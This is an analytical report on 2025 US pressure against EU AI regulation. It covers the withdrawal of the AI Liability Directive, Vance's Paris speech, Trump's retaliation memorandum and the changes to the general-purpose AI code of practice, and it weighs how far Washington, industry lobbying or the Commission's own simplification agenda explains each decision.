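# US government pressure on the European Union's AI rules in 2025 and the European Commission's response

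## The EU's AI rules and the US case against them

In 2025 the second Trump administration pressed the European Union to loosen its rules on digital technology. That year the European Commission, the EU's executive, dropped a bill on liability for harm from AI, softened parts of a code of practice for AI developers, and proposed to delay parts of its main AI law, the AI Act. The Commission had its own reasons for cutting rules and had begun to act on them before Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. Most of what US officials attacked early that year was also not AI law. The Commission's three decisions were therefore not necessarily concessions to Washington.

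### Who makes the rules, and when they apply

The Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit, amend and adopt them. The Commission and national authorities share enforcement. The Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT or DG CONNECT) handles digital policy. Its officials enforce the EU's rules for online platforms, digital markets and AI, according to the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*. LexBlog reports that its political head for the 2024–2029 term is Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish former member of the European Parliament. Her title is Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy.

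The AI Office is part of DG CNECT, according to Steptoe's *The EU AI Office Is Established*. The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) dates the Commission decision that created it to 24 January 2024. The office has more than 125 staff in six units. Some units deal with safety and compliance, while others promote AI in robotics or health care, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Its regulatory work centres on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which can do a wide range of tasks. The office identifies which of these models carry "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable ones, and draws up codes of practice with developers and outside experts.

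The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024. It sorts AI systems by the risk of their use, as the European Commission's *AI Act* describes. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The next tier is high-risk systems, where errors can harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include software that sorts CVs, credit scoring and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. Most other systems carry few duties or none. General-purpose AI (GPAI) models have a separate set of duties because a single model can have many uses, which makes it hard to classify by use.

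These parts start at different times. In the original version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the duties of GPAI providers from 2 August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due on 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year after that. (The two high-risk dates no longer hold. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026, the subject of White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), put them off.)

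The original text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, also delayed the power to fine GPAI providers. The GPAI chapter applied from August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", which contains that power, so for a year nobody could punish providers for breaching their duties. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office gained the power in August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate a model directly (with access to source code if necessary), and require a provider to fix a model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the ceiling for Alphabet, Google's parent company, above €9 billion.

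When the Trump administration took office, almost none of the AI Act applied yet. That probably made it more vulnerable to pressure than a law already in operation, because legislators can postpone a rule without taking away a protection anyone already has.

### Simplification before Trump

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former Italian prime minister, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He counted "around 100 tech-focused laws and over 270 regulators" active in digital networks across the EU (Legal Dive). He also reported that more than half of Europe's small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) named regulatory obstacles and paperwork as their greatest challenge (Lawfare). According to ANSA (2024), Draghi criticised the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy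 law, most sharply. He warned that with such legislation "we are killing our companies".

According to Pinsent Masons, he wanted the Commission to remove overlaps and inconsistencies between the AI Act and the GDPR. He also cited the AI Act's extra duties for GPAI models above a set threshold of computing power as an example of excessive precaution. He made this criticism as an adviser to the Commission, two months before the US election.

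Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, included the essence of Draghi's advice in her mission letters to incoming commissioners, according to ECIPE's *Rules Without End*. She put Valdis Dombrovskis in charge of the work, which the Commission calls simplification. On 29 January 2025, the Commission set targets to cut administrative costs by at least 25 percent for all firms and 35 percent for SMEs by the end of its mandate in 2029. The 25 percent cut amounts to €37.5 billion a year. Eunews (2025) traced the commitment to Draghi's report.

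That announcement came nine days after Trump's inauguration, but the policy was already in the mission letters of the previous autumn, so it can hardly have been a response to him. The Commission's plans for AI are less clear. Its February factsheet, *Making Europe simpler and faster* (2025), lists a digital simplification package among at least five "omnibus" proposals for the year. An omnibus is a bill that amends several laws at once. The entry mentions cybersecurity but not AI. The Commission therefore planned to trim digital rules before it heard the US case, but the factsheet does not show that it planned to change the AI Act's deadlines.

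### Vance in Paris

Vice-President JD Vance made the US case against the EU's AI rules on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, in his first major policy speech since taking office. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) provides a full transcript of the roughly 15-minute speech.

He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and first argued that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He cited forecasts that the world would spend roughly $700 billion on AI in 2028, said more than half would probably go to the United States, and credited the country's open regulatory environment for this. He did not consider other explanations, such as deeper capital markets. He asked for international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it, urged Europeans in particular to be more optimistic,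 and invited other countries to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations".

He took a harder tone on American companies. He said the administration was troubled by reports that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on US tech firms that operate internationally, and added, "America cannot and will not accept that." He did not identify the governments or the measures.

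Vance then gave two EU laws as examples. The first was the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content. He complained of its "massive regulations" on taking down content and policing "so-called misinformation". He supported protecting a child from a predator online, but distinguished this from keeping an adult away from an opinion that a government dislikes. The second was the GDPR, under which he said small firms face endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines, and some simply block EU users.

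He also argued that the loudest demands for strict AI rules often come from companies that already dominate the market, so politicians should ask whether a safety rule serves the public or the incumbent. This is a reasonable worry about AI safety law in general, but it fits poorly with his complaint about the DSA, in which he defended some of the largest incumbents in the world from rules they did not want. Near the end he allowed that not all concerns about safety "go out the window".

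Vance does not name the AI Act in the transcript, but Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, listed it with the DSA among the laws he had called onerous. A Reuters report published by VOA, *Vance tells Europeans that heavy regulation could kill AI* (2025), opened with his attack on Europe's "massive" regulations on artificial intelligence, though in the speech he used that word to describe the DSA. Duball, in *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit*, correctly reported that Vance had not named the AI Act and thought the omission notable.

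The inaccurate accounts are understandable. The US vice-president warned against excessive AI regulation in front of the Commission's president, six months after the EU's AI law entered into force, and there was little doubt that he meant the EU. But he did not say which articles to amend or which dates to move, so officials in DG CNECT could have learned from him only that he wanted less regulation.

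European leaders were using similar language. Duball reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said, "We will simplify." Von der Leyen defended the need for safe AI and then promised to cut red tape (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*). Her promise repeated a policy that the Commission had published two weeks earlier.

### The memorandum of 21 February

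Ten days after the speech, Trump backed these complaints with a threat of retaliation. *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines*, a presidential memorandum, committed his administration to act when a foreign government's taxes or regulations impose certain fines, penalties, taxes or other burdens on American companies. The memorandum covers burdens that are discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to transfer significant funds or intellectual property to the foreign government or its favoured firms. Any one of these is enough, so a law that treats American and European companies alike can still qualify if its burden is disproportionate.

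In choosing a response, officials must consider four kinds of measure:

- taxes on US companies;
- regulations that could inhibit their growth or "intended operation";
- measures that could make them jeopardise their intellectual property;
- anything else that undermines their global competitiveness.

The last item leaves very little out.

Tariffs are the main tool. Trump also told the US Trade Representative to decide whether to reopen investigations under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States investigate and retaliate against foreign trade practices it considers unfair. These investigations concerned the digital services taxes of France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom, which fall on the local revenues of large technology companies. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Issues Directive to Prevent the Unfair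 Exploitation* (2025), overstates this as an order to renew the investigations. American businesses were also to get a channel for reporting foreign rules that hurt them. No tariff followed automatically, because Trump had ordered reviews and recommendations.

Trump ordered a separate review of EU content rules. He instructed the Treasury and Commerce secretaries and the Trade Representative to investigate whether any practice in an EU country or the United Kingdom leads US companies to develop or use their products in ways that undermine free speech "or otherwise moderate content", and to recommend countermeasures.

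The memorandum does not name the AI Act or any other EU law. The fact sheet names two, the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest digital firms, and warns that both will face scrutiny. *When Trump defends his GAFAM*, from the French think tank IRIS, argued that the administration plainly had the AI Act in mind, along with the GDPR, the DMA and the DSA. The memorandum's criteria are broad enough to cover the AI Act, since its duties on GPAI providers could inhibit a company's growth. But nearly every regulation could do that, and the laws White House officials singled out by name did not include the AI Act. It is safer to conclude that the memorandum gave the administration grounds to retaliate over the AI Act later, but did not yet call for any change to it.

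### Different rules, different complaints

By the end of February 2025, US officials had objected to at least four sets of European digital rules. They had also objected to the European rules on AI, but only in general terms.

| Rules | Who enforces them | US objection by the end of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | The Commission, for the largest platforms | Censorship; burdens on US platforms |
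| Digital Markets Act | The Commission | Control over how US companies deal with consumers |
| GDPR | National data protection authorities | Compliance costs and fines for small firms |
| Digital services taxes | National governments | Appropriation of US revenue |
| AI Act | The AI Office for GPAI models; mainly national authorities for other systems | None by name; a general warning against excessive regulation of AI |

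The DSA provoked the strongest feeling. In July 2024 the Commission had preliminarily found that X, the platform owned by Trump's ally Elon Musk, was in breach of it. Adamson and Madhani report that Vance had suggested rethinking US commitments to NATO if Europe cracked down on X.

These complaints call for different remedies. The Commission cannot repeal a French tax, and delaying the high-risk rules would not help a platform under investigation for its moderation. But DG CNECT handles the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act under the same Executive Vice-President, so the Commission could in principle give way on AI in order to hold firm on platforms. SpaceDaily, citing sources close to the matter, reported that von der Leyen froze plans to fine Apple under the DMA in late 2024 for fear of damaging relations with Trump. If the sources were right, the Commission was adjusting to the new administration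 before that administration had made any formal demand.

In April 2025, the US made a demand specifically about the EU's AI rules, in a letter opposing the code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Over the following months, trade talks and tariff threats added pressure on the EU's digital rules as a whole.

### What would show that pressure worked

Four tests help to decide whether US pressure changed a given decision.

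The first is timing. The change has to come long enough after the demand for officials to have acted on it. A Commission proposal passes through several departments before the commissioners adopt it, so a decision made a few hours or days after a speech was almost certainly in preparation already. The Apple report complicates this a little, since officials can also give way to a demand they expect.

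The content of the Commission's changes should also match what US officials asked for. If the Commission drops a particular duty that they wanted removed, that is useful evidence of US influence. A general reduction in regulation is weak evidence, even if US officials asked for it, because so many others were asking for the same thing.

Comparing a change with earlier plans is the hardest test to apply here, because Draghi and Vance both wanted lighter rules, and either's influence could explain a lighter rule. But their aims differed. Draghi was chiefly concerned with overlapping laws and the burden on European firms, especially small ones, while the Trump administration was defending large American companies. A change that mainly helped the biggest US developers, or that went well beyond what the Commission had already announced, would more likely reflect US pressure.

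The last test is testimony from people involved. It is somewhat unreliable, since US officials have an interest in claiming a victory and the Commission has an interest in denying that it yielded to a foreign government. An internal document from the time of the decision would be better evidence, as would an official's admission against their own side's interests.

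## The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

On the evening of 11 February 2025, hours after Vance spoke in Paris, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 bill that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. Of the Commission's three decisions on AI that year, this one came soonest after a US complaint, and the timing is most of the evidence that the two were connected.

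### What the directive would have done

Someone who sues for damages in an EU country usually has to prove that another person was at fault, that they themselves suffered harm, and that the fault caused the harm. The European Commission proposed the *AI Liability Directive* in 2022 to address its concern that AI can make this excessively difficult, because victims often cannot tell how a system reached its output or who is responsible for it.

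Suppose an employer uses software to rank CVs, and a rejected applicant suspects that it ranked her lower because of her ethnic origin. Under the proposal, once she had presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, she could have asked a court to order the employer or the developer to hand over evidence about the software. Courts could have made such orders only for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, and would have had to limit them to what was necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the company she was suing refused to comply, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care unless it proved otherwise.

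The proposal would also have eased the proof of causation. If the evidence showed that the developer had trained the software on poor data, in breach of the AI Act, the applicant would normally still have to show that the poor data led to her low ranking, which might require an expensive analysis of the model. The directive would have let the court presume that link where it was likely in the circumstances. She would still have had to prove the breach itself, and that she didn't get the job because of the low ranking. EUbusiness explained that the developer could have rebutted the presumption, for example by proving that something else caused the damage. The developer could also have avoided the presumption by showing that she had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself, which would have given developers a reason to be open.

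The bill was fairly cautious. It did not reverse the burden of proof, and the Commission left strict liability, meaning liability without fault, to a later review. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points to a recital that excluded damage caused by a human decision if the AI system had only given advice. An employer could have argued that a recruiter made the final choice, although a court might have rejected that argument if the recruiter had just followed the system's ranking of candidates. In Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc adds that the bill left the definition of fault to national law and so did little for victims when nobody was clearly at fault.

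The AI Act works mainly by prevention, imposing duties on developers and users and having authorities punish breaches. A rejected applicant can complain to an authority or ask for an explanation, but the Act does not give her compensation. The liability directive would have let her use a breach of the Act in her own lawsuit. A separate EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, now covers software and provides compensation without proof of fault, but only for injury, property damage and lost data. It does not cover discrimination, so the applicant has to rely on national law. However, Peter Craddock, a lawyer, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that differences between national regimes do not usually mean "massive differences in terms of outcome".

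### A slow and unpopular bill

Parliament and the Council suspended work on the proposal until they had adopted the AI Act, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission was still working to pass the proposal in July 2024, seven months before it moved to drop it. That month it sent Parliament and the Council a new version that took account of the final Act, which is reproduced in the Council of the EU's *AI Liability Directive* (2024).

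National governments were much less keen. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) describes growing opposition in the Council, led by France. In October 2024 France called the bill unjustified and warned that it could "do more harm than good". Austria, Belgium and Czechia feared that its complexity would make the law less certain. The power to order disclosure caused the most discussion, partly because several countries, including Italy and Lithuania, had nothing comparable in their own law. Even the Netherlands and Sweden, which were more sympathetic, found the text too complex. Czechia pointed out that no court cases showed that new legislation was needed.

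France already opposed the directive before Trump won the US election in November 2024. Its objections, and those of its neighbours, concerned national court procedure, not American companies.

Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), was the Parliament's lead negotiator on the directive. He opened a consultation in January 2025 and planned committee and full Parliament votes for early 2026. But the internal market committee's draft opinion, published the same month as the consultation opened, called the directive "premature and unnecessary". According to Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, the EPP later took the same position in the committee, as did the liberal Renew group and the right-wing Patriots.

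The bill was contested but still pending. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, had expressed interest in continuing with it.

### The evening of 11 February

Vance gave his speech in the morning. The Commission adopted its 2025 work programme the same day and published it that evening, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive*. The Commission presented the programme to Parliament on 12 February, which is probably why some reports date the withdrawal to the day after the speech.

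An annex to the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2025* (2025) listed 37 proposals that the Commission intended to withdraw within six months. The AI Liability Directive was number 32. The Commission gave "No foreseeable agreement" as the reason and said it would assess whether to table another proposal or choose another approach. It used the same wording for a bill on patents essential to technical standards.

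This reason was accurate but not very informative. Parliament did not plan to vote until 2026, so there was no prospect of agreement in 2025. Many other proposals on the list had been stuck for far longer, including an equal treatment directive proposed in 2008.

A speech in the morning is very unlikely to have put the directive on a list of 37 bills that the Commission adopted the same day. But a few days earlier, Agence Europe's *Work programme for 2025 focused on simplifying EU rules* had described a draft with only 28 withdrawals. One of them was the proposal to end seasonal clock changes, which the Commission then decided not to withdraw (Fortuna, Armangau and colleagues, 2025). At least ten other proposals must therefore have been added between that draft and the final version.

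The liability directive may have been a late addition to the list of bills to be withdrawn. Datta and Hartmann (2025) wrote in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*, a report for the news site Euractiv, that the Commission "added" it to the list in the final programme. If so, the decision came in the days around the Paris summit, three weeks into Trump's term, and officials could have been acting on what they expected Washington to want. This is the best evidence for US influence, but it is weak. The Commission added at least nine other bills at the same time, so a last search for stalled bills would explain the addition equally well.

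### Washington, industry or Virkkunen

Datta and Hartmann thought the withdrawal could be understood as a "strategic manoeuvre" to present the EU as open to investment and to show goodwill to the new US administration. Nannini argued that the timing suggests a deliberate move towards American priorities. These are inferences from the sequence of events and the political mood, and no official or document confirms them. Other observers thought US pressure mattered less. Verfassungsblog accepted that it may have influenced the Commission but considered the bill's prospects already poor before the summit, and Duffourc wrote that the bill was "always on shaky ground in Europe". Mügge and Saari (2025) argued in *The EU AI Policy Pivot* that the Commission could not gather enough support, so the withdrawal was a sign of "dissensus, not consensus".

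The most useful account of what happened inside the Commission is Bertuzzi (2025), *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped*, published by MLex, a news service that covers regulation. It reported that Virkkunen had strongly pushed for the withdrawal, while Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the bill, was "not fully invested in defending the file". Nannini reports that McGrath defended the directive in public that same day. The accounts are compatible, since a commissioner can defend a bill in public without having fought for it among colleagues.

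If Bertuzzi is right, Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of DG CNECT, had a large influence on the decision. McGrath's justice department was handling the bill, so she was giving up another commissioner's legislation, which is easier than giving up one's own. Her motive is less clear. She may have wanted to please Washington, but the Commission had already made simplification a priority before Trump took office, and that is enough to explain what she did.

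Virkkunen denied that the United States had anything to do with the withdrawal. In an interview with the *Financial Times* on 14 February, three days after the speech, she said that the push to deregulate was not "dependent on the US" and added, "We are very committed to cut bureaucracy and red tape" (*Europe relaxes AI regulation*, 2025). Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump* reports that she gave this as the reason for scrapping the liability proposal and also promised to limit reporting duties in the code of practice for AI developers. Her denial is weak evidence by itself, since she could hardly have said otherwise, but it fits what the Commission had been saying since the previous autumn.

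Voss rejected the official explanation but did not blame Washington. He told the IAPP that the "sudden U-turn" was probably due to "pressure from industry lobbyists", who he said saw any liability rules as an existential threat to their business models. He said the Commission had "caved", and on LinkedIn he accused it of choosing a "Wild West approach" that would benefit only big technology companies. Nannini reports that the post disappeared within a day and assumes, without direct evidence, that the EPP's leaders had pressured Voss.

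Voss accused the Commission of surrendering to lobbyists. He had no reason to protect it, and accusing it of surrendering to a foreign government would have hurt it more, so his accusation counts somewhat against US government pressure as the explanation for the withdrawal. However, he cited no specific meeting or letter as proof, and he had just lost a bill that he was leading through Parliament.

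Industry wanted the directive withdrawn. The European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, welcomed the decision, and industry groups argued that the revised Product Liability Directive already covered the problem (Kroet, 2025, *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*). Companies had been making their case in Brussels for years before Vance arrived. In the consultation before the 2022 proposal, most businesses called strict liability disproportionate, and the Commission left it out. Since the largest technology companies are American, corporate lobbyists and the US government both pushed for withdrawal in 2025, and nobody outside the Commission can easily separate their effects.

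### From announcement to withdrawal

The February list was not final. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented it, said the Commission could be persuaded to keep a proposal if Parliament and the Council showed they would do extensive work on it.

On 7 April, MEPs Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, wrote to the Commission to ask for an updated liability proposal in its coming digital simplification package. According to Nannini, they argued that negotiators had taken key safeguards out of the AI Act on the promise that the liability directive would cover them.

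Two days later Virkkunen defended the withdrawal before Parliament's legal affairs committee. As Kroet (2025), in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*, reports, she now argued that member states implement a directive in different ways, so this one would not have produced uniform rules. She also wanted the AI Act fully in place before the Commission proposed anything new. (The postponement of the Act's high-risk rules in 2026 pushed that moment further away.)

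Her point about uniformity is an odd reason to have no law at all. In 2022 the Commission had called a directive the most suitable instrument because it left countries some flexibility. If that had proved a mistake, the Commission could have proposed a regulation, which applies identically in every country, as a study for Parliament had recommended in September 2024. Withdrawal instead left 27 national regimes in place. Her argument seems to defend a decision already taken rather than explain why it was taken.

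The internal market committee called for rejection of the bill in May. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and made it official on 6 October with a notice in the EU's Official Journal, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). By then the list had shrunk by five, to 32 proposals. One of the five removed was the 2008 equal treatment directive, which the Commission had described in February as "blocked" and unlikely to progress. The Commission could evidently keep a proposal that lacked agreement, but it chose not to keep the AI Liability Directive.

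### How much Vance could have changed

Vance did not call for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive in his speech, according to Roll Call's transcript. Trump's memorandum threatening retaliation against burdensome foreign rules could not have prompted the withdrawal announcement, because it came ten days later.

Withdrawing the directive would also have been an unlikely concession to the biggest American AI developers. Its power to obtain evidence covered only high-risk systems, so it would have most affected companies that make or use software for purposes such as hiring and credit, many of them European. The study for Parliament had proposed extending it to general-purpose AI, but the Commission's text did not do so. A concession to Washington would more likely have concerned the platform rules that Vance had attacked.

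The Commission changed its mind about the directive between July 2024, when it updated the bill, and February 2025. In those months Draghi published his report, France hardened its opposition, a new Commission took office and Trump won the US election. The timing alone does not show which of these events caused the change, though an internal note on when and why the directive joined the withdrawal list might. Without such a note, the most likely explanation is that Virkkunen wanted fewer digital rules and few governments would object to losing this bill. The change of government in Washington may have made her case easier to win or brought the decision forward, but the directive would probably have failed anyway.

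## The US letter against the code of practice for general-purpose AI

In April 2025, the US Mission to the EU, Washington's diplomatic office in Brussels, sent a letter about the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The letter was the first known US request for specific changes to the EU's AI rules, and it came two months after the Commission announced the end of the AI Liability Directive.

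### A voluntary code with a legal purpose

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and ChatGPT appeared while legislators were negotiating it. They added duties for general-purpose AI models late and in general terms, leaving the details to codes of practice. For example, the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of those models, but it does not explain what that involves.

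Thirteen experts selected by the AI Office began work on the code in September 2024. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One working group covered transparency and copyright, and three covered systemic risk. About 1,000 companies, governments, campaign groups, rightsholders and others could comment. The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and on 11 March 2025. The AI Act required a final text by 2 May 2025.

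The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), published in March, set out two commitments for all GPAI providers and 16 more for those whose models carry systemic risk. A company in the second group would decide in advance how much risk it considered acceptable, test each model against that standard, and use the result to decide whether to release it. It would also bring in outside assessors, protect the model from theft, and report to the AI Office on the model and any serious incidents.

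Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still comply with the AI Act and show the AI Office in another way that they do. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Politico that signatories "benefit from increased trust" and a lighter administrative burden. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. But the drafters wrote in the March preamble that following the code was not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office would still judge compliance, so companies had good reason to care about the text.

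### What the letter asked for

On 25 April 2025, *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported that the US Mission had written to the Commission and several European governments to oppose adopting the code in its current form. The letter was not public, but *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, 2025) described it a day later, citing a person familiar with it. According to that person, the letter called the code excessively burdensome, raised concerns about the AI Act as a whole, and offered EU officials the help of US government technology experts.

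Politico obtained the letter. *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) quotes the letter's main legal complaint: "Several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act." The Mission also borrowed the Commission's new language about competitiveness and asked for improvements "to better enable AI innovation".

Press accounts differ on what the United States wanted the Commission to do. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported that the letter insisted on the code's withdrawal, but it relied on a Bloomberg story that used the word "ditch" in its headline and said only that the letter opposed the code in its current form. A later version of the story, *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), added that the letter asked the EU to pause the phased implementation of the entire AI Act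 unless it addressed the US concerns.

The most precise account is by Bertuzzi (2025), in *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice*, because MLex had seen the detailed US commentary. The administration asked the Commission to pause the AI Act's implementation, or at least to fix the flaws in the code. It wanted:

- more flexibility;
- less prescriptive measures;
- closer alignment with the AI Act;
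- stronger protection of trade secrets;
- a clearer relationship with EU copyright law.

The Mission probably requested the pause as a starting point for negotiation and realistically hoped to get amendments to the code. It would have had little reason to send such a list if it simply wanted the code gone. *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by STM, a trade association for academic publishers, reports that the letter even acknowledged that the draft had improved.

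The letter's legal complaint was partly right. The March draft required external assessment of most models with systemic risk, while a recital of the AI Act allows internal or external testing. But the code was meant to turn broad duties into specific steps, so it had to include details that are not in the Act. The useful test of each step was whether a provider could meet its legal duty without it, and a provider arguably could do so without external assessment.

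### The Commission's reply and the missed deadline

Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received the letter. The 2 May deadline then passed without a final code. In Kroet's *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, an AI Office official said the Commission had "received a number of requests" to keep consultations open for longer. The official saw no sign that American companies had changed their attitude to the code since Trump took office, and called them "very proactive". These comments about the companies did not address whether the US government's letter had affected the Commission.

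The explanation for the delay is plausible. In March, weeks before the letter became public, the chairs wrote that they would need "additional time for consultation and deliberation". Many others were also unhappy with the draft. STM reports that Spain and other governments wanted a comprehensive revision, and that rightsholders thought the copyright section was too weak. In Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, twelve European digital associations called the draft "encouraging" but insufficient because it still required too much reporting. The US letter may have contributed to the delay, but the timetable was already at risk for other reasons.

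### What changed between March and July

The experts published no further draft before the final code came out on 10 July 2025. These were the main changes:

| Subject | Third draft, 11 March | Final code, 10 July | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against model theft | At least RAND security level 3 (SL3) or equivalent | Provider defines its own security goal | Looser |
| Publication | Information the public needs to understand systemic risks, where necessary | Summaries, where necessary, with an exemption for comparatively safe models | Looser |
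| Outside evaluation before release | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | Required, with exceptions | Mostly kept |
| Copyright opt-outs outside robots.txt | "Best efforts" to comply | Identify and comply | Firmer |
| Datasets collected by others | Reasonable efforts to check how they were gathered | No such measure | Looser |

The security change was smaller than it looks, because companies gained freedom over the standard of protection but still had to plan for much the same types of attacker. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of protection for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run it. The March draft set level 3 as the minimum, meaning protection against well-resourced criminals and insiders but not against states. Under the final wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator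 Risk Treatment* (2025), signatories "define a goal that specifies the threat actors" they intend to stop. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) still requires that goal to cover insiders and non-state outside attackers.

The March draft already limited the duty to publish to what was necessary for assessing and mitigating risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the final code asks for high-level summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, and exempts models considered "similarly safe or safer" than others. The AI Office still receives the full reports, so this change reduced the public's access to information more than the regulator's.

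The outside evaluation requirement is the most telling provision because American companies opposed it most strongly, and it stayed in the code. A provider can skip the evaluation only if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter in practice because there are few qualified evaluators.

The copyright commitments became stricter in one way and looser in another. Website owners can tell automated crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, and there are other machine-readable ways to refuse the use of a work. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft of EU AI Act-Related General-Purpose AI* (2025) explains that the March draft made robots.txt binding but required only "best efforts" on the other methods. The final text dropped the "best efforts" qualification, though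 it covers only protocols that are recognised standards or widely used. It also dropped a commitment to check whether datasets acquired from someone else had respected opt-outs, which was a gain for developers.

Signatories must also keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, longer than the March draft required.

The number of commitments on systemic risk fell from 16 to 10, mostly because the drafters combined them, so the count is a poor measure of how much the code softened. For example, the drafters moved outside evaluation into the rules on risk analysis and put whistleblower protection under the commitment on how a company allocates responsibility for risk.

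### Rights risks became optional before the letter

The April letter cannot have caused the change that most angered members of the European Parliament, because that change was already in the March draft. The December draft had listed "large-scale discrimination" among the systemic risks that every provider of a top model had to assess. In March the experts removed it from that list and made it optional for companies to consider risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

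Seven MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen later that month. They objected that dealing with these risks was "suddenly entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports. They also warned that providers who adopted more extreme political positions could distort European elections. Brando Benifei, the first signatory, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the weaker text. The timing is consistent with this, since the draft appeared a month after Vance's speech in Paris.

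There is better evidence for another explanation. Big model providers had asked for exactly this change in a confidential joint paper on the December draft, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. They argued that discrimination depends mostly on how people use a model, which makes it hard to measure in the model itself. The paper also mentions that the chairs had raised removing this risk as an open question in their feedback form. The idea was therefore under discussion in the consultation on a draft published a month before Trump took office.

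The final code moved part of the way back towards the MEPs' position. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they draw up their list of possible systemic risks, but only four risks are always on it: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This move would be surprising if US pressure had been driving the text after April.

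### The companies asked first

Google's German subsidiary sent the joint paper to Germany's digital ministry on 25 February 2025, according to the German parliament's lobby register (*Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung*, 2025). The paper already contained the main complaints of the US letter, which the press reported two months later. The companies wrote that the code went beyond the AI Act, threatened trade secrets and was too prescriptive. They asked for security rules based on outcomes and wanted outside assessment to be optional. They called giving outsiders deep access to a model a "red line".

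Google made similar points in its two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which it sent to the German finance ministry on 17 February. It complained about "unclear due diligence on dataset acquisitions", a measure that later disappeared. Microsoft sent *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* to the German economy ministry on 8 April, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). Microsoft also wanted outside assessment to be voluntary and asked the drafters to remove harmful manipulation from the list of mandatory risks.

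The companies got some of the changes they wanted. The final text removed discrimination from the mandatory list, made the security goal more flexible and dropped the dataset checks. It did not make outside assessment optional, and it kept harmful manipulation on the list. The companies had also asked for "reasonable efforts" in place of "best efforts" on opt-outs, but the final text uses neither phrase.

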